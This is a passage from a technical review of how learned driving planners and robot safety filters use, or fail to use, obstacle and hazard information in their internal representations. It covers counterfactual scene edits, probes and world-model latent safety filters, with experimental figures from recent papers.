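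The same thing happened in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a new probe recovered the original accuracy in every network he checked. On two of the tasks, these deletions reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%, which would usually count as evidence that they did not use the feature. He then used iterative projection to delete up to 100 of the 128 dimensions. In nine of ten network-task combinations, this removed between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance, while deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 4%.

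The one exception was a network that tracked odd and even. After 23 deletions, the feature could no longer be decoded linearly, but the network still solved the task just as well. It may have had a nonlinear copy of the feature, or it may not have needed the information at that layer.

Jiang's check is to train a new probe after every deletion and see whether it fails. This takes very little compute and catches remaining linear copies, but not nonlinear ones. The check matters for a guardrail because a cost may take the larger of two entries that both represent the person. Deleting either entry alone wouldn't change the cost, even though raising either one in an empty scene would change it. Adding a person to the scene changes both entries.

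## Driving planners and obstacles they could have avoided

Researchers can test what information a planner uses without editing its latents. They can connect a different planner to the same perception system and see whether it avoids obstacles the original planner hits, or they can change the scene and see whether the plan changes. Two experiments from late 2026 did this with driving models, and the relevant output in both is the planned path.

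### One perception system and seventeen planners

UniAD is a driving model that turns camera images into a planned path. Its modules detect and track vehicles, map the road, forecast how each vehicle will move and predict the space vehicles will occupy. A learned planner attends to the modules' internal features and proposes six waypoints, half a second apart. An optimiser then pushes the waypoints away from the space that vehicles are predicted to occupy.

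*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) froze UniAD's perception and replaced only its planner with each of sixteen textbook planners. Each one combines one of four ways to choose a path with one of four ways to decide how to drive along it. The planners received UniAD's detected vehicles, forecasts and road masks, along with the car's own motion and a command to go left, right or straight on. They received neither a detailed map nor the true positions of other cars, and they sent their waypoints to the same controller as UniAD's planner.

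The best of the sixteen planners first searches for a path that a car could physically drive around stationary obstacles. A numerical optimiser then chooses the speed and steering for the next three seconds and keeps the lowest-cost plan that doesn't collide with any vehicle's forecast position. The costs are hand-written, and *Look* tuned their weights on a different benchmark and copied them over unchanged.

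The test took place in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives and inserts extra cars. A run's score, from 0 to 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average rating for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort. Over 436 scenarios, UniAD's own planner scored 32.0. Of sixteen textbook planners, nine scored higher and seven scored lower. The best reached 41.8, a gain of 9.7 with a standard error of 1.4. Picking the best planner after seeing the scores slightly exaggerates its lead, but the runner-up, which used the same optimiser and a different path search, scored 41.0.

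| Inserted car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner | Gain (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 | 18.8 ± 4.2 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 | 17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 | 15.1 ± 8.0 |
| Same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 | 10.8 ± 3.4 |
| Several types | 21.1 | 30.9 | 9.8 ± 5.4 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 | 8.1 ± 3.0 |
| Steers at the test car | 13.9 | 12.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

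UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the best textbook planner hit it in 13. The textbook planner loses this advantage when the other car steers at the test car. UniAD's forecasts don't show these cars turning, so the textbook planner lacks the information it needs to avoid them.

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those scenarios, the best textbook planner completed the route, and in 131 it also hit a car. In the remaining 20, it neither completed the route nor hit a car. Look attributes the 31 crashes to UniAD's planner but does not decide what caused the 131, because he did not rerun the planners with the true positions of the other cars.

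### Why this shows more than a probe does

A probe only has to output a label, but a planner that steers around a stationary car needs the car's position, early enough to act and consistently from one frame to the next. If the planner avoids the car, the perception system gave it enough information to do so. The textbook planner also can't have learned to recognise cars itself, as a large probe might, because it never receives the images or the latents.

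The experiment is weaker evidence of what UniAD's planner uses. The textbook planners take decoded positions and forecasts as input, while the learned planner takes the features behind them. The planners share "the same perception" only in the sense that they use the same frozen network. Their camera images differ because the cars accelerate differently. Every run starts at 1 m/s, but one second later UniAD's planner has reached 3.5 m/s and the best textbook planner 2.2 m/s, which gives the slower car more time to detect what is ahead.

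Look checked whether this caution explains the gain. The gain was 14.6 points in the 110 scenarios where the two speeds differed by less than 0.5 m/s over the first four seconds, but only 4.0 points in the 133 where the textbook planner was more than 1.5 m/s slower. Caution therefore probably doesn't explain the average gain, though it could explain some of the 31 completed runs. The scoring may also help the textbook planner pass standing cars, because HUGSIM doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane.

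UniAD's complete system does respond to obstacles, although the learned part of its planner apparently makes little use of the obstacles it detects. In *NeuroNCAP* (2024), an earlier set of simulated crash tests, the learned planner alone crashed in 87.8% of runs with a stationary car in the lane. Adding the optimiser reduced this to 34.8%. A simple rule that brakes when UniAD detects something in the lane less than two seconds ahead crashed in 9.6%. UniAD's perception detected the stationary car 97% of the time at 5 to 15 metres.

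The optimiser is the nearest thing in UniAD to a guardrail cost. It minimises a hand-written function of the predicted occupancy and the distance from the original plan, so it depends on obstacles by construction. But in some of the crash tests it steered the car into the obstacle, because it doesn't take enough account of the car's size and moves each waypoint separately. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that on ordinary recordings the optimiser lowered the rate of collisions with other road users from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate at which plans hit the edge of the road from 1.72% to 7.83%.

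### Removing the pedestrian from the picture

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the scene instead of the planner. They tested six released driving policies, networks that map sensor data to a planned path. DiffusionDrive and LTF use a front camera and the car's own motion, and DiffusionDriveV2 adds a laser scanner. The other three, SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5, are vision-language-action models.

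The researchers edited each recorded frame in two ways. For the removal edit, they outlined a pedestrian near the car's path, deleted the person and filled the hole with plausible background. For the lighting edit, they darkened and tinted the image to resemble night and left the pedestrian in place. Let $X^O_t$, $X^R_t$ and $X^N_t$ be the positions that a policy plans to reach after $t$ seconds, given the original frame, the frame without the pedestrian and the night-style frame. The two plan changes are

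$$F = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \lVert X^O_t - X^R_t \rVert, \qquad I = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \lVert X^O_t - X^N_t \rVert$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ runs from 0 to 2.5 seconds in steps of 0.1. $F$ measures how much the pedestrian matters to the plan, and $I$ measures how much the plan moves for a reason that Yang and colleagues consider irrelevant.

To check the edits, the researchers ran an independent object detector, which found the pedestrian in 100% of the original images, 8.5% of the images after removal and 89.9% of the night-style images. The filled-in background could also disturb a policy, so they pasted similar patches onto empty road. This changed the plans by 5% to 17% as much as removing a pedestrian did. Most of the change in $F$ therefore comes from the pedestrian, and a weak response is unlikely to mean that the removal failed.

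A plan can also move towards the pedestrian, so a large $F$ is not enough to show avoidance. Yang and colleagues count a response as genuine avoidance if $F$ is at least 0.5 metres and the pedestrian's presence raises the average clearance by at least 0.5 metres. If they have a night-style plan to compare, $F$ must also exceed $I$. The distance thresholds are easy to meet. A car that brakes gently, at 0.5 m/s², is $t^2/4$ metres behind its original plan after $t$ seconds, which averages 0.5 metres over the 2.5 seconds. If the pedestrian is straight ahead and the car wouldn't have reached them in that time, the clearance rises by the same amount.

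The main test used 246 scenes from Singapore. The car was stationary in most of them, so the researchers also ran each scene with the policy's speed input set to 4 and 8 m/s, giving 4,428 cases across the six policies. A case needs a reaction if the plan made without the pedestrian would pass within a metre of where the pedestrian actually went. The policies genuinely avoided the pedestrian in 15 of the 787 cases that needed a reaction, or 1.9%. The count of 15 is lenient, because there were no night-style plans at the two added speeds and the condition $F > I$ did not apply there. At the recorded speeds alone, 53 cases needed a reaction, and a policy avoided the pedestrian in one of them.

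To compare the policies with people, Yang and colleagues used a different set of frames and a score from −1 to 1:

$$\text{HS} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[\Delta A + \Delta C + \Delta T + \tanh(\Delta S / 1\,\text{m})\right]$$

Each $\Delta$ is the value with the pedestrian visible minus the value with the pedestrian removed. $A$ is 1 if the plan avoids a collision and 0 otherwise, $C$ is the smallest clearance in metres (limited to the range 0 to 1), $T$ is the share of the 2.5 seconds that passes before the car comes within a metre, and $S$ is the average clearance. The six policies scored between 0.00 and 0.10, and the recorded human drivers scored 0.57.

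This comparison favors the human drivers. Nobody knows how they would have driven on an empty street, so Yang and colleagues compared each human path with a policy's plan for the frame without the pedestrian. Those two paths differ for many reasons besides the pedestrian, which is why they call 0.57 a reference and not a ceiling.

### Policies that look safe because they plan short

The table gives each policy's results on the second set of frames. Planned distance is relative to the human driver's. The last column gives collisions at 8 m/s, first with the pedestrian visible and then with the pedestrian removed. Both counts use the pedestrian's recorded path.

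| Policy | Planned distance | HS | Average $F$ / average $I$ | Collisions, visible / removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 7.6 / 9.2 |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 9.9 / 10.7 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 3.1 / 6.1 |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 40.5 / 36.6 |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 32.1 / 29.8 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 11.2 / 11.2 |

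DiffusionDrive rarely hits anyone, but this isn't good evidence of caution, because it plans to cover only half the distance a human would and would hit the pedestrian almost as rarely if it couldn't see them. AutoVLA plans to cover about the same distance as a human and collides about four times as often, again with little difference between when it can see the pedestrian and when it can't. Seeing the pedestrian helps DiffusionDriveV2 the most, lowering its collision rate from 6.1% to 3.1%, but that drop is based on only a few cases.

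The policies also respond in different directions. In the Singapore scenes at the recorded speeds, DiffusionDrive seldom responded clearly, but when it did, it gained a median of 2.16 metres of clearance. SimLingo responded more often than the other five combined, and it moved towards the pedestrian in 32 scenes and away in 13.

For every policy, the night-style edit moved the plan further on average than removing the pedestrian did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the lighting edit changes every pixel and the removal changes only a small part of the picture. A careful driver might also slow down in the dark, but DiffusionDrive planned to drive 37% faster in the night-style images, and LTF and SimLingo sped up too. All three then passed closer to the pedestrian.

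*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did the reverse, inserting hazards into real street scenes. It tested seven planners on 3,181 pairs of images, and every planner's path entered the hazard region in more than 78% of cases. AutoVLA's plans moved further in response to the hazards than those of an older planner, ST-P3 (1.97 metres against 1.57), but entered the hazard region more often (81.9% against 78.1%). These rates don't show how much responding to the hazards reduced entries, since the plans for the unedited scenes might have crossed the same regions even more often. They do support measuring whether a plan moves separately from whether it avoids the hazard.

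### Weak use, with decodability unknown

Yang and colleagues' test is open-loop: each policy makes a plan from a recorded frame but never carries it out. A policy that would brake a second later, as the pedestrian came closer, gets no credit. The added speeds also make the inputs inconsistent. AutoVLA, for example, takes four successive frames from each camera, and in many scenes these show that the car carrying the cameras is stationary, while the speed input is 8 m/s.

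Unfamiliar images explain some results better than others. SimLingo learned to drive in a simulator, so all the real frames were outside its training domain. The other five policies had training data similar to the Singapore scenes, so unfamiliar images alone are unlikely to explain the 1.9% figure. The comparison with human drivers used frames from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Those frames were also unfamiliar to DiffusionDrive, LTF and DiffusionDriveV2.

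*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tests AutoVLA and two Alpamayo models, using the Alpamayo models' own data format. These models write a short explanation before they output a path. The researchers removed the object that the explanation named, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, but the new paths did not always match them, so a model's text can reflect a change in the scene correctly when its path doesn't. Even in unedited scenes, when Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would go left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 cases.

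None of these removal tests shows whether the policies' latents contain information about the pedestrian, and the probes that detected pedestrians on matched simulator images were applied to other models. In *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Alpamayo 1.5's internal states, but to predict the quality of its paths rather than to detect pedestrians. The model refines random noise into a path in ten steps, and the quality of the path depends on the noise. With one camera, using a probe after the first step to choose among sixteen candidate paths gave an average error 17.8% lower than choosing at random. So the model's states contain information about the quality of its plans, which ordinary sampling does not use because it takes whatever path the noise produces.

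Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, tested both decodability and use, but for vehicles instead of pedestrians. The policies they studied receive other vehicles' positions directly instead of camera images. They trained linear probes to predict where each nearby vehicle would go. Before simulated crashes, the probes' signal for the area around the car became strong only in the last second, too late for the policy to avoid the collision. The researchers then shifted one vehicle's latent along a probe direction, for example so that it appeared to be heading into the car's path. The car's own plan changed in 36 of 59, 37 of 58 and 40 of 64 cases for the three policies. This is indirect evidence of use, because they read the plan with another probe, not from the policy's actions. The results suggest that some crashes happen because the information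 arrives late, which a test that only removes objects can't distinguish from a failure to use it.

### The car's own speed as a shortcut

A likely cause of the weak response to pedestrians is that driving policies can predict most human driving from the car's own motion, or ego status. In 73.9% of the nuScenes data, the car drives straight. Li and colleagues trained a small network on the car's speed, acceleration, turning rate and navigation command, without camera input. Its average distance from the human path was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.46 for UniAD and 0.37 for VAD, a similar model, when their planners also received the car's motion.

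With blank images, VAD's object-detection score fell from 45.5 to 0, but its planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. With the images restored and the speed input halved, the error rose to 3.19 metres.

Suppose a driver spends three seconds braking for a pedestrian, and the dataset contains two frames per second. In the first of the six frames, only the pedestrian explains why the car is about to slow down. In the other five, the car is already slowing, so its speed and acceleration predict most of what follows. A network that learns to continue the current motion will match the driver well in those five frames and fail in the one where braking has to begin. The car's motion plays the same role as the pavement did for the pedestrian probe.

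The usual evaluation wouldn't reveal this failure. When Yang and colleagues removed the pedestrians, the policies' distance from the human path on the nuScenes frames changed by at most 0.07 metres. But the shortcut can't be the whole explanation, because these policies respond to images. The night-style edit changed their plans, and Manalu and colleagues found that blanking Alpamayo 1.5's cameras moved its path by an average of 3.28 metres. In HUGSIM, UniAD's planner also more than tripled its speed in the first second instead of maintaining it. It is unknown whether a shortcut of this kind caused those crashes.

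### Measuring the influence of each vehicle

If the distance from the human path mostly reflects the car's own motion, it can't show which objects a planner depends on. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, therefore measured this directly in SparseDrive, a planner that represents each detected vehicle or person as a separate vector. They set one object's vector to zero, reran only the planning part of the network and recorded the relative change in the path. They compared this influence with a rough estimate of whether the object could physically matter:

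$$\rho_i = c_i \cdot \max(\pi_i, \tau_i) \cdot \omega_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the detector's confidence, $\pi_i$ is the object's overlap with the car's path, $\tau_i$ is higher when a collision is closer in time, and $\omega_i$ gives more weight to vulnerable road users. An object with high influence and a low $\rho_i$ is a suspected shortcut.

Objects that could matter ($\rho_i \geq 0.6$) had an average influence of 0.046, and objects that couldn't ($\rho_i < 0.2$) averaged 0.005, so SparseDrive uses relevant objects about nine times as much as irrelevant ones. But the most influential irrelevant object in each frame averaged 0.048, about as much as a typical relevant one. Guo and colleagues call this occasionally severe reliance on spurious cues. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets the maximum over about 40 irrelevant objects per frame against an average over relevant ones, and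 the maximum of that many small, noisy effects will be well above their mean.

Masking the suspected shortcuts raised the average distance from the human path from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, so it barely affected the standard measure. The audit covered only 81 frames and one real planner, and did not include driving the resulting paths. The method identified shortcuts accurately in a synthetic test, with an F1 score of 0.92, but the planner in that test was a simple program into which the researchers had built the shortcuts.

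An object that the car could never hit may still be informative. For example, a row of parked cars shows where the edge of the road is, and a planner that uses them to find the edge would look as though it had learned a shortcut. Jeon and colleagues found some sign of this dependence when they removed all the other vehicles from their simulated scenes. The policies left the road more often, even though removing the vehicles should have made driving easier.

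## Safety filters that read a world model's latent

None of these driving policies has a separate guardrail cost. The closest existing systems are robot safety filters, which check each action before the robot takes it and override it if they predict a failure. Several recent filters make this check with a learned function of a world model's latent. For some of them, researchers have both probed the latent and measured how often the filter prevents failures.

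### From a failure classifier to an override

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter for failures that are easy to recognise in an image but hard to write down as a formula, such as spilling a bag of Skittles. They first train a failure classifier $\ell(z)$, which should be positive for safe latents and negative for failures, by minimising

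$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}} \max(0,\, \delta - \ell(z)) + \frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{fail}} \max(0,\, \delta + \ell(z))$$

A safe latent adds nothing to this loss once its score is above the margin $\delta$, and a failure adds nothing once its score is below $-\delta$. Reversing the sign of $\ell$ gives a learned guardrail cost.

The classifier recognises a spill only after it has happened, which is too late to prevent it. The filter therefore also learns a value function $V$, the worst score the robot will reach even if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Apart from a discount factor that helps training, it satisfies

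$$V(z) = \min\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(f(z,a))\}$$

where $f$ is the world model. Suppose the robot has just yanked the open bag up by its bottom. Nothing has fallen out yet, so $\ell(z) = 0.8$, but every possible next action leads to a spill with a score of $-1$. Then $V(z) = -1$, and the filter already treats the state as unsafe. While $V$ is positive, the robot follows its ordinary policy. Otherwise a safety policy takes over and chooses the action with the highest predicted value.

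Model-predictive shielding is a simpler design without a value function. The world model predicts the results of the robot's next few actions, and the classifier turns each predicted latent into a failure probability. If the highest probability reaches a threshold $\epsilon$, the robot switches to a prepared fallback, such as holding still.

A filter overrides the plan instead of adding to its cost, so it has no weight $\lambda$ that could be too small. But the filter still depends entirely on the latent. Nakamura and colleagues write that the robot can only be guaranteed to try to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

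### Wax that overheats out of sight

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested filters whose cameras could not show everything relevant to safety. In the first experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to keep the wax from exceeding 72°C. A colour image shows some of the melting but not the temperature, which an infrared camera measures. The robot's ordinary policy left the pan on the hotplate, so a working filter had to lift it. A filter with both cameras lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while a filter with only the colour camera failed to lift it in 17 of 20.

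The researchers also trained linear probes to predict from a single encoded image whether the wax was too hot.

| Image | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Share of the label's uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.870 | 0.626 | 0.221 |
| Infrared | 0.969 | 0.983 | 0.801 |
| Both | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.853 |

Accuracy is the share of images that the probe classifies correctly, and it can be high simply because overheating is rare. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on safe images and the accuracy on overheated ones, so a probe that always predicts "safe" scores 0.5. If 15% of the images showed overheated wax, for example, the colour probe's two scores would mean that it classified 97% of the safe images correctly but only 28% of the overheated ones. A probe that always predicted "safe" would have an accuracy of 0.85, almost as high as the colour probe's.

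The last column shows the usable information a linear probe can extract, as a share of the entropy of the safe-or-unsafe label. If 15% of images were overheated, that entropy would be 0.61 bits, and the colour image would remove only 0.13 bits of it. This measure separates the two cameras much more clearly than accuracy does. All the figures come from about four test recordings, so small differences between them mean little.

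Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy call this an estimation gap, because the robot's observations do not reveal whether it is currently violating the constraint. A third world model complicates the apparent link between the weak probe and the failed filter. This model also received only colour images, but it was trained to reconstruct the infrared images as well. A probe on its encoder removed even less of the uncertainty, 15%, yet its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

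The models seem to differ mainly in how they predicted the effects of actions. On recorded sequences, the colour-only model wrongly predicted overheating in about 17% of the safe cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with both cameras. In one example, it predicted overheating even though the robot was lifting the pan. The colour-only filter often intervened well before the wax was too hot, but its safety policy, which had learned inside this world model, usually left the pan on the hotplate. Training the third filter with infrared images corrected this response, but the filter still intervened earlier and less consistently than the one with both cameras. So a probe on the current latent can miss how the cost differs between the predicted results of different actions, which is what matters most to a planner.

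The outcome was worse in a simulated version of the task. A vehicle heats up while it is on a hot disc, but the colour image shows the burn only after the vehicle leaves. The colour-only safety policy stopped the vehicle on the disc, where no burn would appear, and the heat kept rising. Its classifier could detect only the visible burn, a correlate of overheating, and the policy avoided that instead of the overheating itself. This is also an example of a learned cost that fails when it is optimised.

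### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. A failure meant that more than five grains had visibly spilled. A linear probe on the current colour image had an accuracy of 0.994 and a balanced accuracy of 0.988, and it removed 96% of the uncertainty.

The filter in this experiment used model-predictive shielding, so its classifier scored predicted latents. The researchers turned the override off, ran 50 trials with a full bottle and recorded the highest failure probability for each chunk of actions that caused a spill. With the colour camera alone, this probability was below 0.2 for more than half of these chunks. With the camera and a touch sensor on the robot's finger, it was below 0.2 for only one chunk.

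The colour-only system could recognise spilled rice but could not reliably predict the spill, because no image showed whether the bottle was full. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy call this a prediction gap. The classifier's training doesn't explain the gap, because they trained the classifier on the world model's own predictions. Averaging over 196 patches can dilute a small signal, but it doesn't explain the gap either, because the version with the touch sensor also averaged them.

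Missing information about the bottle's contents may not fully explain such low failure probabilities either. Half of the training recordings used an empty bottle, so we might expect a probability closer to one half when the tilt is steep enough. The probabilities may be lower because the world model predicts a single latent instead of a range of outcomes. A latent partway between "rice on the plate" and "clean plate" need not get a failure probability of one half.

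The problem barely showed in a test on recorded sequences. After three frames of history, the colour-only model predicted whether later frames were safe with an F1 score of 0.988, compared with 0.991 for the version with touch. Most of the sequences were probably easy because they did not depend on the bottle's hidden contents.

To make the filter safer, the researchers lowered its threshold by conformal calibration. They sorted the failure probabilities from the 50 spills and set the threshold $\epsilon$ near the lowest, so that the failure probability for a new spill of the same kind would fall below it at most about 12% of the time. The threshold was 0.02 for the colour-only filter and 0.24 for the one with touch. They then ran each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

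| Filter | Full bottle: robot poured (%) | Empty bottle: robot poured (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14 | 18 |
| Colour and touch | 14 | 60 |

The two kinds of trial make a counterfactual pair, because only the rice differs. The colour-only filter stopped the robot almost as often when there was nothing to spill, so its decisions barely depended on the rice. If its failure probability were replaced with a random number and the threshold calibrated in the same way, the robot would pour in about 12% of trials with either bottle. With only 50 trials per bottle, the colour-only filter's results are hard to distinguish from that.

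Calibration can guarantee a limit on missed failures for any score. If the score is poor, the guardrail meets the limit by stopping the robot more often. The guarantee is therefore not evidence that the guardrail uses the right information.

### Safe and unsafe states with the same latent

Some of these errors are impossible for any classifier to correct. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) starts from the fact that if an encoder gives two states the same latent, any function of the latent and the action gives the same output for both. If an action is safe in one state and unsafe in the other, the filter must be wrong about one of them. Either the camera didn't record the difference or the encoder discarded it. A second encoder on the same images can help only if the first one discarded the difference.

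Real latents are almost never exactly equal, so Mootz and colleagues sort recorded transitions into cells with similar latents and similar actions. They define the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. For example, if 60 of 100 safe transitions are in a cell with no unsafe transitions, 30 are in a cell with one unsafe transition, and 10 are in a cell with nine, the overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least those 40 safe transitions to accept no unsafe ones. A real classifier can distinguish transitions within a cell, so the overlap is useful for comparing latents but is not a limit on every filter.

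They used it to compare three ways of including safety labels in a simulated task where a robot pushes a ball past a block. In the first design, the labels train only a classifier on the world model's frozen latent. In the second, they also help train the world model. In the third, they train a separate encoder that only the filter uses. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. When all three designs had the same limit on missed failures, its filter also refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. This is only one task, but the result suggests that a guardrail may do better with its own encoder than with one that learned only to predict the next latent.

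*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that compares the world model's predicted latents with the ones the encoder later produces, and becomes more conservative when they differ. This should help when the world model predicts badly. But if a fact is missing from both latents, as the temperature of the wax could be, comparing them won't reveal it.

### Good classifiers and poor filters

Even when a latent contains the relevant information, a filter may not learn to use it well. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025), Tabbara, Yang and colleagues trained failure classifiers and safety filters on five pretrained image encoders. They measured how closely each classifier's output followed the true distance to failure, and how many time steps per episode the robot spent in failure with each filter. An encoder that produced a good classifier did not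 always produce a good filter.

The table shows four of the encoders in a task where a simulated car drives to a goal among hazards. Without a filter, the car averaged 61.1 violations per episode. DINO and DINO-CLS are the same network, but DINO supplies all the patch vectors and DINO-CLS supplies only the summary token.

| Encoder | Classifier correlation, frozen | Violations, frozen | Classifier correlation, fine-tuned | Violations, fine-tuned |
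|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.923 | 57.7 | 0.927 | 35.8 |
| DINO-CLS | 0.901 | 48.6 | 0.899 | 30.7 |
| R3M | 0.871 | 73.4 | 0.924 | 48.5 |
| VC1 | 0.785 | 53.5 | 0.789 | 19.4 |

VC1 had the weakest classifier of the four, but after fine-tuning its filter had the fewest violations. Excessive caution doesn't explain its advantage over DINO, because the car reached the goal about equally rarely with both (24% and 26% of episodes). The fine-tuned comparison is imperfect because the researchers fine-tuned each encoder separately for the classifier and the filter, so the two used different latents. With frozen encoders, they shared the same latents, and the difference between VC1 and DINO was much smaller. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that the size of DINO's latent, about 75,000 numbers, makes the value function hard to learn.

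Another of their tasks shows the effects of the encoder and the world model separately. A humanoid robot had to put an apple into a bowl without its hand touching the bowl. Without a filter, it averaged 4.98 violations. When the filter scored the current latent and proposed action directly, the robot averaged 1.88 violations with R3M and 3.52 with DINO. When the filter scored the world model's prediction of the next latent, the robot averaged 8.14 with R3M and 1.86 with DINO. R3M's latents apparently contained useful safety information but were hard to predict, so checking the predictions was worse than having no filter.

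To test which parts of an image the filters used, Tabbara and colleagues also covered one small square at a time with a black or white patch and recorded how much each filter's value changed. In images with a cube in front of the car, only the filters on DINO-CLS and VC1 responded mainly to the cube, and the VC1 filter responded more to the top of the cube than to the front, which the car would hit. This method is closer to a test of use than the correlations are, because it changes the input and measures the filter's output. But covering part of the cube with a patch doesn't show the filter an empty road, so the change in value could partly be a response to the patch itself.

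*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that scores a state by its similarity to a picture of what the robot should avoid, which might remove the need to train a classifier. When the filter compared the world model's own latents in a simulated driving task, its balanced accuracy was only 0.755. Its false-positive rate was 48%, which appears to mean that it accepted nearly half of the unsafe states as safe. Training a small network on labelled positions to transform the latents before the comparison raised balanced accuracy to 0.942 and reduced the false-positive rate to 8%. The information about position was already in the latents, but the similarity between raw latents did not depend on it strongly enough.

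### A risk head trained on predicted latents

Deng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Triggered Search*, train the guardrail on the same kind of predicted latents it will score. They freeze a world model and a policy that proposes plans. The world model predicts the latents that would follow from each plan, and a small risk head scores them together with the planned actions. The risk head's training examples therefore include the world model's prediction errors, and the researchers label each example by whether the plan caused a violation in the simulator. If any score is above a threshold, the controller searches for a plan that the risk head accepts and that is as close as possible to the original. Otherwise it leaves the plan unchanged.

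| Task | Violations without the search (%) | Violations with the search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom: move between rooms | 21.50 | 2.33 |
| Reacher: move a jointed arm | 84.50 | 37.83 |
| PointMaze: cross an unfamiliar maze | 50.00 | 8.59 |
| Cube: move a block | 2.31 | 1.14 |
| PushT: push a T-shaped object | 16.51 | 15.43 |

The risk head may not cause all of the remaining violations. In Reacher, the controller could search only four times per episode and then followed the original policy. A different planner used the same risk heads but minimised only predicted risk after an alarm. It reduced violations in Reacher to 22.0%, but it also reached the goal less often, in 68% of episodes instead of 80%.

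Deng and colleagues then tested which inputs the risk head needs by measuring how often it scored a dangerous plan as riskier than a safe one when both started from the same image. With only the current latent, the result is exactly 0.5, because the head gets the same input for every plan. Adding the planned actions raised it only to 0.547 in TwoRoom and 0.527 in Reacher, but the predicted latents raised it to 0.791 in both. A guardrail that scores only the current latent can therefore detect danger but can't help the planner choose an action that avoids it.

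In unfamiliar mazes, predicted latents were not enough to prevent violations. On 64 development tasks, a risk head with a single summary latent allowed violations in 46.88% of cases. Letting it attend to the image's patches gave the same rate, even though the patches show where the walls are. Extra training on altered maps and a bias towards the predicted position reduced the rate to 29.69%. The best version reduced it to 3.12% by using a position probe to predict where the robot would be, then looking up the danger around that point on a map decoded from the image.

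A good ranking doesn't guarantee a good threshold. In PushT, a later version of the risk head ranked dangerous plans above safe ones 98.5% of the time when the plans shared a starting point, but danger scores from different starting points were hard to compare. A threshold that accepted all 242 safe proposals missed 96.5% of the dangerous plans. A lower threshold caught 96.5% of the dangerous plans but rejected 17 safe proposals, and the share of episodes that ended safely at the goal fell slightly. Evaluating a probe only by its ranking would therefore miss how poorly a filter with a single threshold would work on this latent.

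### Constraints on decoded geometry

JEPA-Shield, which Kim, Yuceel and colleagues published the same month, bases its whole safety check on decoded quantities. One network predicts the robot's future positions from the world model's predicted latents. Another decodes a map of unsafe areas from the current image's patch vectors. A hand-written constraint $g$ then checks whether the robot would enter an unsafe area, leave its workspace or, if it is a tractor with a trailer, jackknife.

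The predicted positions can be wrong, so the researchers compare predictions with actual movements in 1,000 held-out recordings and surround each predicted position with a range of possible ones. The plan must satisfy the constraint at every position $x$ in the range $\mathcal{T}_h$, for every future step $h$:

$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{T}_h} g(x, \hat{O}) \ge 0$$

where $\hat{O}$ is the decoded map. If the predicted gap to a parked car is 0.4 metres and the prediction could be off by 0.5 metres, the worst case is a gap of −0.1 metres, and the shield rejects that part of the plan. The robot can then fall back on an earlier part of the plan that ends in a safe stop.

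In three sets of 96 simulated parking tasks, JEPA-Shield parked in 84.4% of trials with a car, 82.3% with a tractor and trailer, and 99.0% with a car in photorealistic scenes. It had no collisions or other violations in the 288 trials, which is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 1%. A comparison planner used a probe trained to predict the distance to the nearest obstacle from the latents, and added a large penalty when the probe predicted a collision. That planner was unsafe in 36.5%, 41.7% and 12.5% of trials in the three sets, in the same order.

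Decoding positions and obstacles explains only part of this difference. When the researchers kept the decoded quantities but removed the shield, the tractor was still unsafe in 34.4% of cases. In that task, most of the improvement came from making the constraint a hard limit with a safe stop available.

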